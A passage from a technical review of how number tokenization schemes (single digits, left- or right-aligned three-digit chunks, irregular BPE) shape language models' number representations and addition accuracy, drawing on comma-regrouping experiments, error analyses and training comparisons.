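# How number tokenization shapes the way language models represent numbers and do arithmetic

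## How language models split numbers into tokens

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into pieces called tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and gives the model each token's position on that list. The model's output is also a series of tokens, which the tokenizer turns back into text. Most common English words have their own token. A finite vocabulary can't contain every number, however, and developers have settled on several ways of splitting numbers into tokens.

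Single-digit tokenization makes every digit its own token, so 8302080 becomes seven tokens, 8|3|0|2|0|8|0. Three-digit chunking gives every number from 0 to 999 its own token and cuts longer numbers into groups of up to three digits. Left-to-right (L2R) chunking counts the groups from the first digit and yields 830|208|0. Right-to-left (R2L) chunking counts from the last digit and yields 8|302|080, the grouping that people mark with commas. OpenAI's early GPT models used irregular tokenization, in which the cuts depend on the statistics of a text sample, so even consecutive numbers can be split differently. For example, the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3 cut 2249 as 2|249, 2250 as 22|50 and 2251 as 225|1.

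This variety raises two questions. The first is what effect the tokenizer has on a model's accuracy at addition, its internal representation of numbers, and the steps it takes to reach an answer. The second is whether findings about how one model adds also hold for a model with a different tokenizer. Singh and Strouse (2024) noted in *Tokenization counts* that earlier work on the parts of a model that do arithmetic had used only single-token operands. The same parts may not do the same job when an operand is seven tokens long.

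### Byte pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use a variant of byte pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a method of data compression. Training starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, which can represent text in any script. The program counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a sample of text. It adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, replaces that pair with the new token throughout the sample, and counts again. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose beforehand, which for GPT-3 was 50,256 ordinary tokens.

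For example, suppose the text consists of 100 (six times), 200 (five times), 710 (three times) and 711 (once). The most common pair is 0-0, which occurs eleven times, so 00 becomes the first new token. The most common pair is then 1-00, with six occurrences, followed by 2-00 with five, so 100 and 200 become tokens. The next merges are 7-1, with four occurrences, and 71-0, with three. If the vocabulary is full after these five merges, 710 is a single token but 711 is still split into 71 and 1.

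To split new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. With the toy vocabulary, 7100 becomes 7|100, because 00 merges first and then joins the 1 to form 100. But 7101 contains no 00, so the merges for 71 and 710 apply and it becomes 710|1, which shares no token with 7|100 even though the two numbers differ by only one.

Real vocabularies have the same flaw on a larger scale. Singh and Strouse mapped all three-digit strings in GPT-3's tokenizer and found that nearly all multiples of ten have a single token, but saw no other clear structure in which strings have one. The tokenizer splits four-digit numbers in several different ways. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* describes the same pattern in GPT-2, where numbers that are common in text, such as those up to 100 or a year like 1945, tend to be one token, and rarer ones are split into several. The GPT-2 and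 GPT-3 tokenizer could also attach a preceding space to a number, so the same digits might have one token at the start of a line and another in mid-sentence.

### Splitting the digits before the merges

Developers who want numbers split consistently usually leave BPE unchanged and add a step before it. A regular expression (a pattern that describes a class of strings) cuts the text into pieces, and BPE can merge only within a piece. The part of the pattern that matches digits therefore determines how numbers are split.

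Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a third-party reimplementation of OpenAI's tokenizers, has `\p{N}+` as the digit rule for GPT-2 and GPT-3. This rule matches an unbroken run of digits of any length, so BPE operates on the whole number. The rule `\p{N}` matches one digit at a time, so BPE cannot merge digits. The rule `\p{N}{1,3}` matches up to three digits at a time, starting from the left and taking as many as it can, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. A copy of OpenAI's tokenizer file on Glama contains this rule for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, stores its splitting rules in a source file. In Hex's copy of that file, *llama vocab*, the patterns for Llama 3 and Qwen2 are identical except for the five characters `{1,3}`.

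Grouping digits from the right takes a more complex pattern, because a regular expression reads from the left and must check how many digits remain. Hugging Face used `\d{1,3}(?=(\d{3})*\b)`. The part from `(?=` onwards is a lookahead, which accepts a match only if the remaining digits, up to the end of the number, form complete groups of three. For 8302080, the pattern first tries 830, which fails because four digits remain. It then tries 83, which leaves five and also fails, and then 8, which leaves six and succeeds. Both directions give the same groups when a number has three, six or nine digits.

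A splitting rule can forbid merges but cannot create tokens, so it is imperfect evidence of how a tokenizer splits numbers. *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for tokenizers, describes two tokenizers built with UnigramLM, an alternative to BPE that starts from a large stock of candidate tokens and prunes it. Their rules allowed groups of three digits, counted from the left in one and from the right in the other. Neither tokenizer ended up with any token of two or more digits, and both split a set of test texts identically, digit by digit. According to Singh and Strouse, the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 does have every number token its rule allows, one for each string of one, two or three digits. These 1,110 tokens include 080 and 80 as separate entries.

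### Right-aligned groups in Trinity Large

At least one large model now uses right-to-left chunking outside experiments. Arcee AI's Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, splits 1234567 into 1|234|567. In the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues explain that they split numbers this way so that every three-digit token stands for a fixed place value (hundreds to units, or the corresponding thousands), and they cite Singh and Strouse's finding that this helps arithmetic.

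Arcee succeeded on its second attempt. It first borrowed a lookahead pattern, `(?=(\d{3})+(?!\d))`, which marks a cut at every position where the remaining digits divide evenly into threes. The cuts were correct, but the tokenizer was sometimes very slow. At each position in a run of digits, the software reads ahead towards the end of the run, and if the remaining digits don't divide evenly into threes, it steps back one group at a time and checks again. The work therefore grows roughly with the square of the run's length. This matters little for a price or a population figure, but training data also contains documents with very long unbroken strings of digits, and the tokenizer needed minutes to process a single sample of that kind.

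Arcee noticed the problem during early training runs and replaced the pattern with three simple steps. They cap a run of digits at 510, split off a leading group of one or two digits if the length requires it, and divide the rest into groups of three. The steps split every run of up to 510 digits the same way the old pattern did, so Arcee could make the change without retraining.

### Which models use which scheme

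Models in the same family can split numbers differently, because developers change tokenizers between versions. Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 split numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 uses groups of three. DeepSeek made the same change a little later. Hugging Face's overview lists DeepSeek as single-digit, which was true of DeepSeek-V2, but both Hex's and Docs.rs' files for DeepSeek-V3 give the rule as `\p{N}{1,3}`, which allows up to three digits per group. The first OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, split numbers irregularly. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) lists its successor, OLMo 2, among the models that encode a number like 347 as one token. Alibaba's Qwen models have all used single digits from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5.

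Secondary accounts also disagree about Mistral's newer tokenizer, Tekken. Docs.rs assigns it the same pattern as GPT-4, but the llama.cpp file quotes the original pattern from Mistral's tokenizer file. The digit rule there is `\p{N}`, so Tekken probably splits numbers into single digits. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a paper on using language models to choose among numbered options, tested Microsoft's Phi-4 directly. It ran the identifiers 1 to 1,000 through five tokenizers and found that Phi-4 encoded every number up to 999 as a single token.

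| Model | Year | Scheme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | irregular | Singh and Strouse |
| GPT-J | 2021 | irregular | Singh and Strouse |
| PaLM | 2022 | single-digit | Singh and Strouse |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 2022, 2023 | L2R chunks | Glama |
| Llama 1, Llama 2 | 2023 | single-digit | Singh and Strouse |
| Claude 2.1 | 2023 | irregular | Singh and Strouse |
| OLMo | 2024 | irregular | Singh and Strouse |
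| Llama 3 | 2024 | L2R chunks | Hex |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | single-digit | Hugging Face |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | L2R chunks | Docs.rs |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | single-digit | Baeumel and colleagues |
| Mistral models with Tekken | 2024 | single-digit | Hex |
| OLMo 2 | 2024 | multi-digit tokens, direction not stated | Baeumel and colleagues |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | chunks of up to three, direction not stated | *LLM-as-Jev* |
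| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 2024, 2025 | L2R chunks | Docs.rs |
| Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | 2024, 2025 | single-digit | Docs.rs |
| gpt-oss | 2025 | L2R chunks | Docs.rs |
| MiniMax-M2 | 2025 | L2R chunks | Hex |
| Qwen3.5 | 2026 | single-digit | Hex |
| Tiny Aya | 2026 | R2L chunks | Hex |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | R2L chunks | Sirovatka and colleagues |

Google's Gemma 4 (2026) is missing because its splitting rule in llama.cpp only separates lines. How it splits digits depends on its list of merges and can't be determined from the rule alone. For the Claude models after 2.1, Hugging Face reported only a rumour that they group digits from right to left.

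Irregular splitting has largely gone out of use, but no single method has replaced it. Singh and Strouse suspect that OpenAI chose chunks because they let a model train on more numerical data with the same number of tokens. They add that longer tokens also reduce the number of tokens needed to write a number. For example, 8302080 takes three tokens when split into chunks and seven when split into single digits.

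### From tokens to an answer

The model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector that it looks up in a table and that is adjusted during training. The table has one row per token and no built-in arithmetic, so under three-digit chunking, 153 and 154 start out as unrelated entries. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, ask how many times a model would have to see 153 in its training text before it could "know" how that number differs from 154. A model with single-digit tokens has only ten digit embeddings to learn and sees each one often in training, but it must assemble the value of 153 from three separate positions.

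The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and feed-forward blocks transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

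One such run through the network is called a forward pass. It yields one output token, which the model appends to the text before running again. Training also works one token at a time. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training loss measures only how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Baeumel and colleagues illustrate the effect on arithmetic with 347 + 231 = 578. Qwen 2 reads this problem as eight tokens and writes the answer one digit at a time, in three passes. Llama 3 reads it as four tokens and has to produce all three digits of the answer in a single pass.

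Carrying makes addition hard to write in this way. Column addition starts at the right, and whenever a column sums to ten or more, a one is carried into the column to its left. Models normally write from the left. In 347 + 258, the hundreds digits add up to 5, but the units sum to 15, which raises the tens from 9 to 10, which in turn raises the hundreds to 6, giving 605. A single-digit model has to get the 6 right on its first pass, before it has written the tens and units digits. Lookahead is the number of less significant digit positions that a model takes into account when it writes a digit, and this sum requires a lookahead of two.

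When a number is split into chunks of digits, the model must handle carries inside a chunk within one pass, and only carries between chunks cross a token boundary. The direction of chunking also matters. Adding 8302080 and 3529456 gives 11831536. Counted from the right, the addends are 8|302|080 and 3|529|456 and the answer is 11|831|536, so each answer token is the sum of the two tokens in the same place. Counted from the left, the answer's first token is 118, which covers different powers of ten from the addends' first tokens, 830 and 352. In Singh and Strouse's tests, switching GPT-3.5 from left-to-right to right-to-left groups raised its accuracy on sums of this kind from 75.6% to 97.8%.

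Researchers cannot tell how a model adds from its accuracy alone, so they use two main tools. One is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity, such as the tens digit of the answer, from the model's internal vectors. If a simple probe succeeds on sums it has not seen, the vectors contain that quantity in an accessible form. Baeumel and colleagues caution that a failed probe does not show the quantity is absent, because the vectors may contain it in a more complex form that the probe missed. A successful probe also does not prove that the model uses the quantity.

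An interchange intervention addresses that last gap. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, say 347 + 231 and 347 + 251, and replaces an activation (the output of some component) in the first run with the corresponding activation from the second. If the answer changes from 578 to 598, that activation carries information about the tens digit that the rest of the network uses. If the answer stays at 578, either the component doesn't help compute this digit or other components compensate for the change. Researchers repeat the test across many components and pairs of prompts to try to isolate a circuit, a set of components that together carry out the computation.

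## Regrouping the digits in prompts to finished models

Researchers can regroup the digits of a number by adding commas to the prompt, which changes where the tokenizer splits the number. Unlike probes and interventions, this doesn't require access to a model's internal vectors, which the makers of commercial models don't offer. Singh and Strouse used this method on OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024, in the first systematic test of how digit grouping affects arithmetic in large commercial models.

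### Forcing right-to-left groups with commas

OpenAI's interface accepts text, not tokens, so Singh and Strouse could not choose GPT-3.5's input tokens directly. Instead, they added commas to the numbers, writing 8,302,080 for 8302080. The tokenizer has no token that mixes digits with a comma, so each comma became a separate token and split the digits into groups of three, counted from the right.

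The task was to add two numbers of seven to nine digits each. The digits of a number this long fill three tokens, whether they are grouped from the left or from the right. Singh and Strouse drew ten random problems for each of the nine combinations of operand lengths, 90 in all. Each prompt began with one to eight solved additions, whose operands had the same lengths and format as those in the problem that followed. The model always chose its most probable next token, so there was almost no randomness in its answers.

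With eight solved examples in the prompt, adding commas raised the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on 90 problems from 75.6% to 97.8%, and that of GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%. More examples mainly helped with numbers without commas, which are grouped from left to right. Going from one example to eight raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 68.5% to 75.6% without commas, and from 95.6% to 97.8% with them. Singh and Strouse therefore used eight examples in most later tests, to test left-to-right grouping under the most favorable conditions.

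### Ruling out other explanations

Commas change how a number is split into tokens, but they also put it in the format people usually use for large numbers. GPT-3.5 may have seen more sums in that format, but this familiarity is unlikely to explain why commas improve its accuracy. When Singh and Strouse replaced the comma with a space, a full stop, a dollar sign or a hash, accuracy hardly changed, even though few texts contain a number like 8#302#080.

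The result holds for whole numbers in prompts that show the model eight examples of the same format, but the choice of mark can matter elsewhere. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 336 arithmetic problems, including some with decimals, in six national formats and found lower accuracy in formats that are rare in training text. GPT-4o's tokenizer produces the same digit groups for 922,436.38 as for 922.436,38, the form common in continental Europe, so a difference in accuracy between those two formats would have to come from the marks.

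Commas also add tokens, and each token gives the network one more position at which to compute. Singh and Strouse tried two ways of adding tokens without changing the groups. In one, they put commas at the left-to-right group boundaries, as in 830,208,0 + 352,945,6, which takes as many tokens as the right-to-left version. In the other, they added one or two extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, which lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to 213 or 240, compared with 247 for right-to-left commas. Neither change brought accuracy near the right-to-left score. The left-to-right commas often lowered accuracy, and GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the end of a number, apparently to complete the short last group.

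That is good evidence about models from 2023, but it may not carry over to current ones. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve*, models released before 2024 did not benefit from meaningless extra tokens, but many recent ones do. With such tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% on competition problems it had to answer without written reasoning. Anyone who repeats the comma test on a current model therefore has to repeat this control too.

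In another test, Singh and Strouse had the model regroup the digits itself. The examples showed a problem without commas and a reply that first copied it with commas and then solved it, as in 3,790,206+6,739,555=10,529,761. GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as when the problem itself came with commas. It can evidently convert one grouping into the other when it writes the result down, but it doesn't make an equivalent conversion internally when it answers immediately. They also prepared a version in which the model copies the problem without commas, to separate the effect of regrouping from that of repetition. Repetition alone can help. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), giving popular models the same prompt twice improved their results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none.

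When GPT-3.5 copied the problems with commas, it also wrote the answers with commas. To test whether the format of the answer alone explained the improvement, Singh and Strouse left out the copying step and asked for answers with commas to problems without them. This helped much less than copying did, so GPT-3.5 also needed to see the operands in right-to-left groups. When the problems had commas and the requested answers did not, accuracy fell as the number of examples grew. After one example, GPT-3.5 followed the requested format only 13.3% of the time and otherwise used commas. After eight, it followed the format 98.9% of the time and made more mistakes.

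### A sum worked in left-to-right chunks

Why would the direction matter? Singh and Strouse suspect a mismatch between the place values of the operand tokens and those of the answer tokens. It shows up when 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 is written out in left-to-right groups, with the value of one unit of each token in brackets:

| Number | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
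| 8302080 | 830 (10,000) | 208 (10) | 0 (1) |
| 3529456 | 352 (10,000) | 945 (10) | 6 (1) |
| 11831536 | 118 (100,000) | 315 (100) | 36 (1) |

The operands' tokens line up, so it is natural to add them pair by pair. This gives 830 + 352 = 1182, 208 + 945 = 1153 and 0 + 6 = 6. The second sum has one digit too many, so its leading 1 carries into the first, leaving 1183, 153 and 6. Joined together, these give the correct answer, 11831536, but the answer's tokens divide it differently. No token holds four digits, so the first token is 118, and the final 3 of 1183 moves into the second token, where it joins the 15 of 153 to make 315. The last token, 36, combines the remaining 3 of 153 with the 6.

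The first answer token therefore has ten times the place value of the first operand tokens, and the other two answer tokens each combine digits from two different sums. With right-to-left groups, each of the three answer tokens is the sum of one pair of operand tokens.

Left-to-right groups don't cause this problem when the answer has as many digits as the operands. If the first operand is changed to 4302080, the total is 7831536, or 783|153|6, and each token has the same place value as the operand tokens above it. If the mismatch lowers GPT-3.5's accuracy, its errors should be concentrated in sums that have more digits than the operands.

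### The wrong fourth digit

Singh and Strouse generated 1,300 new problems, 100 for each of thirteen combinations of operand and answer length, all with answers of at most nine digits. In 900 of them, the answer was as long as the longer operand. With left-to-right groups, GPT-3.5 made 56 mistakes on these (about 94% accuracy). In the other 400, the answer was longer than both operands, and accuracy fell to 8.25%. With right-to-left groups, the model made 25 mistakes across all 1,300 problems.

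This accounts for most of the original gap. Among pairs of seven- to nine-digit numbers drawn the way Singh and Strouse drew them, about 23% have a sum longer than either operand. A model that fails nearly all of those and about 6% of the rest would score roughly 74%, close to the 75.6% they measured.

The failures were also very uniform. GPT-3.5 got 367 of the 400 longer sums wrong. In two of them it gave no valid answer or one of the wrong length. In the other 365, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong, sometimes along with one or more of the next three. In the worked example, the fourth digit is the 3 that spills over from the first pair of chunks. When this digit was wrong, it was off by one slightly more often than by other amounts, but the errors otherwise showed little pattern.

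OpenAI's interface also returned the five most probable tokens at each position. Singh and Strouse used them to estimate a lower bound on the entropy of the second answer token, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. Entropy is −Σ p ln p over all tokens in the vocabulary, and a lower bound is possible because none of the hidden tokens can be more probable than the fifth. The bound was about 2.07 when the model was wrong and 2.06 when it was right. An even spread over ten tokens has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. The correct token was among the top five in 49.6% of the wrong answers, which is also about what picking five of ten tokens at random would give.

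Singh and Strouse infer that GPT-3.5 got the last two digits of the token right and picked the first almost at random. For 8302080 + 3529456, it would have been choosing among 015, 115, and so on up to 915. On that reading, most of the 8.25% of answers it got right were lucky guesses, since a random first digit would be right one time in ten.

Carrying makes sums harder for people, but the number of carries had no visible effect on GPT-3.5's performance in either grouping. For left-to-right groups, this comparison excluded sums whose answers had more digits than the numbers being added. Token frequency also explained little. When GPT-3.5 wrote a wrong token in left-to-right format, that token was more common than the correct one 56% of the time, only slightly above chance.

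Most of the other mistakes were off by one: 24 of the 25 errors with right-to-left groups, and 53 of the 56 that GPT-3.5 made with left-to-right groups on sums that gained no digit. Nearly all of them fell on the last digit of a token. That digit depends on a carry from the next token, which the model has not written yet. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, Van Genabith and Ostermann) traces similar errors in other models to a lookahead of a single digit. Unlike in the earlier errors, GPT-3.5 divided most of its probability between two tokens, and the correct one always came second. Only carries that cross a token boundary seem to cause trouble, so the total number of carries may be the wrong thing to count. But with so few errors, a weak effect of the total would have been hard to see.

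In 600 of the 900 problems whose answer gained no digit, the operands had different lengths, so their left-to-right tokens did not line up. In 352945612 + 8302080, for example, the first tokens are 352 and 830, but 352 counts millions and 830 counts tens of thousands. Even if all 56 mistakes fell among these 600 problems, GPT-3.5 still solved more than 90% of them. It could evidently align operands of different lengths, but it could not write an answer whose groups matched neither operand.

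### Other models, and an explanation for Claude

OpenAI's next versions of GPT-3.5, from June and November 2023, had just as large a gap between the two groupings. The gap was smaller in the March version of GPT-4 and smaller still in the June version, but it widened in the November model, GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models are better at overcoming an awkward grouping, and that the gap widened in Turbo because it was a smaller model. This is a guess, because OpenAI had not published the models' sizes.

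Buckley (2024), a software engineer at Google, repeated the comma test on models from four companies. Each model attempted 300 additions of numbers between one million and one billion, again after seeing eight examples.

| Model | Correct without commas | Correct with commas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 28.3% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.3% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 68% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 90.6% | 100% |
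| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 98.3% |

GPT-3.5 did much worse without commas here than in Singh and Strouse's test, possibly because of the choice of numbers. If Buckley drew them evenly from the whole range, nine in ten had nine digits and about half of the sums had ten digits. A model that fails on nearly every sum that gains a digit would then score around 50%. But a nine-digit number splits into the same three groups from either end, so for most of these problems the commas changed only the grouping of the answer. Some of the improvement may come from the commas marking place value.

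Claude 2.1 gained the most. Its tokenizer split numbers irregularly and had no token for some three-digit strings, so a group between two commas could still take two tokens. All 300 of its answers were still correct, so splitting numbers at regular places seems to have mattered more than giving each group a single token.

Adding commas to numbers of 18 to 20 digits raised accuracy from 0.3% to 72.7% for Claude 2.1, from 35.3% to 85% for GPT-3.5, and from 89.7% to 96.3% for GPT-4o. Without commas, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every problem correctly at both lengths, and the small Claude 3 Haiku scored 99% and 94.3%.

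Buckley's explanation is that Claude 3's tokenizer groups digits from the right, and a simple test gives some support to the rumour about Claude's tokenizer. Buckley asked Claude 3 to copy the number 1000. It wrote 1 when its reply was capped at two tokens, and 1000 when the cap was three. One of the tokens was an invisible one that precedes numbers, so the digits must have come as 1 and then 000. Left-to-right grouping would have produced 100 first. This is good evidence about the tokenizer, but weaker evidence about why Claude 3 adds well, since Anthropic probably changed much else between Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.

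### Regrouping without commas

With an open model, researchers can change the tokens without changing the text. Hugging Face added its right-to-left rule to the tokenizer of Llama 3 8B Instruct, with no further training, and average accuracy on additions rose from 69.9% to 79.1%. After a few examples, the model also wrote its answers in right-to-left groups, although it was trained on left-to-right ones. Hugging Face found no significant difference for subtraction, multiplication or division.

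The gain from right-to-left grouping on sums with answers longer than the operands varied with the number of digits. Right-to-left groups did better when the operands had one digit more than a multiple of three, and their lead was larger with two digits more. At exact multiples of three, left-to-right groups did slightly better. This last result does not follow from Singh and Strouse's argument, because grouping from the left splits the answer to 999 + 111 = 1110 into 111|0, where 111 has a different place value from 999. But at these lengths the operands have the same tokens in both directions, so only the answer changes, and Llama 3 learned to write answers grouped from the left. The result is also hard to reconcile with Llama 3 70B's jump from 68% to 98% in Buckley's test, where most operands probably had nine digits. The larger model may behave differently, or the commas may have helped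 by themselves.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Accuracy was 36.5% when digits were grouped from the left, as usual, and 70.2% when they were grouped from the right. In the problem 8492079913 + 4877278482, for example, the first number is 849|207|991|3 when grouped from the left and 8|492|079|913 when grouped from the right. Both versions use four tokens and no commas, so neither extra computation nor familiar punctuation can explain the difference in accuracy. This is the clearest evidence from a finished model that the grouping itself matters.

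It is less clear how much regrouping matters in general. Zheng and colleagues tested ten-digit numbers, whose length is one more than a multiple of three, and Hugging Face also saw right-to-left groups ahead at that length. Nine-digit operands would have had identical tokens in both conditions. Zheng and colleagues also report one combined score for addition and subtraction. The difference between two random ten-digit numbers has fewer than ten digits only about a fifth of the time, while their sum gains a digit about three-fifths of the time. Subtraction should therefore suffer less from left-to-right groups, which would fit Hugging Face's null result.

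In their other experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that models generally reply in ordinary tokens even when the prompt's tokens are unusual. If Llama 3.1 did so here, it grouped the digits of its answers left to right, although the operands were grouped right to left. It would then be puzzling that its accuracy nearly doubled, because the same combination hurt GPT-3.5.

### Errors in models from 2025 and 2026

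Newer models add long numbers far better than GPT-3.5 did, but not perfectly. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and model set-ups on adding pairs of equally long numbers, with 100 problems for each length from one to 100 digits. The prompt asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code. Most models already made some errors at 20 digits.

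Two kinds of mistake account for most of these errors. In one, which Bie and colleagues call misalignment, the model seems to have shifted one operand sideways before adding. (Singh and Strouse use the word to refer to token boundaries.) For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left makes the sum 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched such a shifted sum, for shifts of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

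The other kind is the close carry error, in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Misalignment and close carry errors together account for 87.9% of errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Close carry errors were the more common of the two for Claude, while misalignment errors were more common for GPT-5 and Gemini.

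The models' errors reflected how they tokenize numbers. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o misaligned operands, they most often shifted one by three places, the length of a full token. The Gemini models and Gemma 3, which read single digits, typically shifted it by one. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the operands was a multiple of three. At other lengths, its left-to-right tokenizer leaves a token of one or two digits at the end of each operand. Misalignment in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also varied with operand length in a pattern repeating every three digits, which did not appear in the single-digit models.

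The GPT-5 result resembles Hugging Face's finding that left-to-right grouping does relatively well when the number of digits is a multiple of three, and it suggests that short tokens also cause some errors. When two nine-digit numbers have a ten-digit sum, the answer's groups don't line up with those of the operands, and the same happens when two seven-digit numbers have an eight-digit sum. The mismatch that Singh and Strouse describe therefore can't explain the pattern alone.

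This evidence is correlational, since Bie and colleagues never regrouped the digits. Some of it also points the other way, because the single-digit models tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help a model track its position in a long number, and that mixing long and short tokens removes part of this benefit. Their evidence about Claude's tokenizer is also incomplete. Anthropic's token counter showed one token for every three digits or part of three, and that count is the same whether the digits are grouped from the left or from the right.

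Close carry errors seem more independent of one another. Bie and colleagues propose that a model gets each close carry wrong with some fixed probability p, so it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, a model would get all 15 close carries in a sum right about 86% of the time. They tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. The position of the first error often matched the prediction closely, especially for Gemma 3, though several models did better than predicted on the last close carry. Nine-digit sums have too few close carries for such a small p to matter much, which may be another reason carries had no visible effect in Singh and Strouse's data.

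The newest models make few errors on short problems. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test with later updates, sanand0 (2025) gives each model seven multiplication problems, five times each. The hardest is 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model solved it in May 2025, but by June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. The test does not vary how the digits are grouped. Adding commas to numbers of seven to nine digits would probably not improve these models' accuracy, because they have no errors left to remove. Commas might still have an effect with longer numbers if the model has to answer immediately. A model that can reason in writing first can regroup the digits itself, as GPT-3.5 did when prompted to by examples.

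### What accuracy leaves open

A finished model has learned arithmetic in one grouping, so its accuracy on a prompt in another depends on both how well the new grouping suits addition and how well the model copes with unfamiliar tokens. When right-to-left groups improve accuracy despite being unfamiliar, that is strong evidence in their favour. Lower accuracy is much harder to interpret, because either factor could have caused it. Hugging Face also tried feeding Llama 3 single digits, and accuracy dropped quickly after the first few digits. But Llama 3 had learned to add in chunks of three, so this is weak evidence about a model that reads single digits from the start.

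The method also depends on whether a model has been trained to follow instructions. Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct randomly chosen tokenizations of ordinary text, and it kept 93.4% of its performance across 20 benchmarks. Base models, which have not had this training, were much more fragile and answered in garbled, misspelled text when given prompts split into single characters. Both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 could usually repeat an oddly split word correctly, but neither could reliably tell it from a misspelled one. A regrouping test on a base model could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

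Singh and Strouse wrote that the "gold experiment" would be to train one architecture on the same data with several tokenizers. One difficulty they saw is that, with the same number of training tokens for every model, a model whose tokenizer groups digits into chunks trains on more numbers.

Training would still not show how a model adds. Singh and Strouse took the regular fourth-digit error as a sign that GPT-3.5 follows some systematic procedure and does not just recall similar sums. This is plausible, but several procedures would produce the same error. GPT-3.5 may never compute the digit that spills over into the second token, or it may compute that digit while writing the first token and then be unable to use it one position later. Either failure would leave the first three digits right and the fourth close to random.

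Models can differ in accuracy without differing in what they represent. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 7B from successive stages of training. Probes could read the carries about equally well from an early version and the final one, but the final version's written reasoning led to more correct answers.

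## Training runs that compare number tokenizers by accuracy

Before the end of 2024, three groups ran small versions of the experiment Singh and Strouse had called for, training models that differed mainly in how they split numbers. Single-digit tokenization performed best in all three when the models started from random weights. Its advantage is less certain in larger models, in models that have already been trained extensively, and in comparisons that weigh arithmetic against language ability.

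### Equal tokens, equal text or equal compute

No two tokenizers allow exactly the same training. Take the line 8302080+3529456=11831536, with a line break at the end. It fills 25 tokens in single digits and 12 in groups of three. Suppose two networks of the same size train on nothing but lines like this one:

| Held equal | Single-digit model | Three-digit model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (300 million) | 12 million sums | 25 million sums |
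| Text (12 million sums) | 300 million tokens | 144 million tokens |

Given the same number of training tokens, the three-digit model trains on about twice as many sums. Given the same text, both models train on the same sums, but the single-digit model uses about twice as much compute, because a network does roughly the same amount of computation for every token. If the networks are the same size, equal compute therefore means equal tokens. A researcher could equalize both text and compute by making the three-digit network about twice as large, but then the architectures would differ.

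Training on the same number of tokens therefore favors tokenizers that group digits into chunks, while training on the same text favors those that split numbers into single digits. The choice matters much less for models trained on ordinary text, where numbers are rare. If digits made up 4% of the tokens and chunking halved the number of tokens they took up, a fixed token budget would cover only about 2% more text.

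### Training on arithmetic alone

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, treated tokenizers as numeral systems, with single digits corresponding to base 10, groups of two digits to base 100 and groups of three to base 1000. They trained models with the architecture of Pythia, a family of open research models, in five sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on between 8,192 and 524,288 addition or multiplication problems. The numbers had one to ten digits, and the problems covered all combinations of lengths as evenly as possible. Half of the experiments started from random weights and half from Pythia's pretrained weights.

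Exactly correct answers in multiplication were too rare to compare, so Zhou and colleagues also measured how far off the answers were in two ways. The first is the relative error, |log(o/g)|, where o is the model's output and g is the correct answer. It is large mainly when an answer has the wrong length or wrong leading digits. The second is the number of digits one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, divided by its length.

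At every model size, models trained from random weights needed fewer training problems to reach the same performance with base 10 than with base 100 or base 1000. Performance levelled off as the training set grew. In multiplication, base 10's lead grew with more data.

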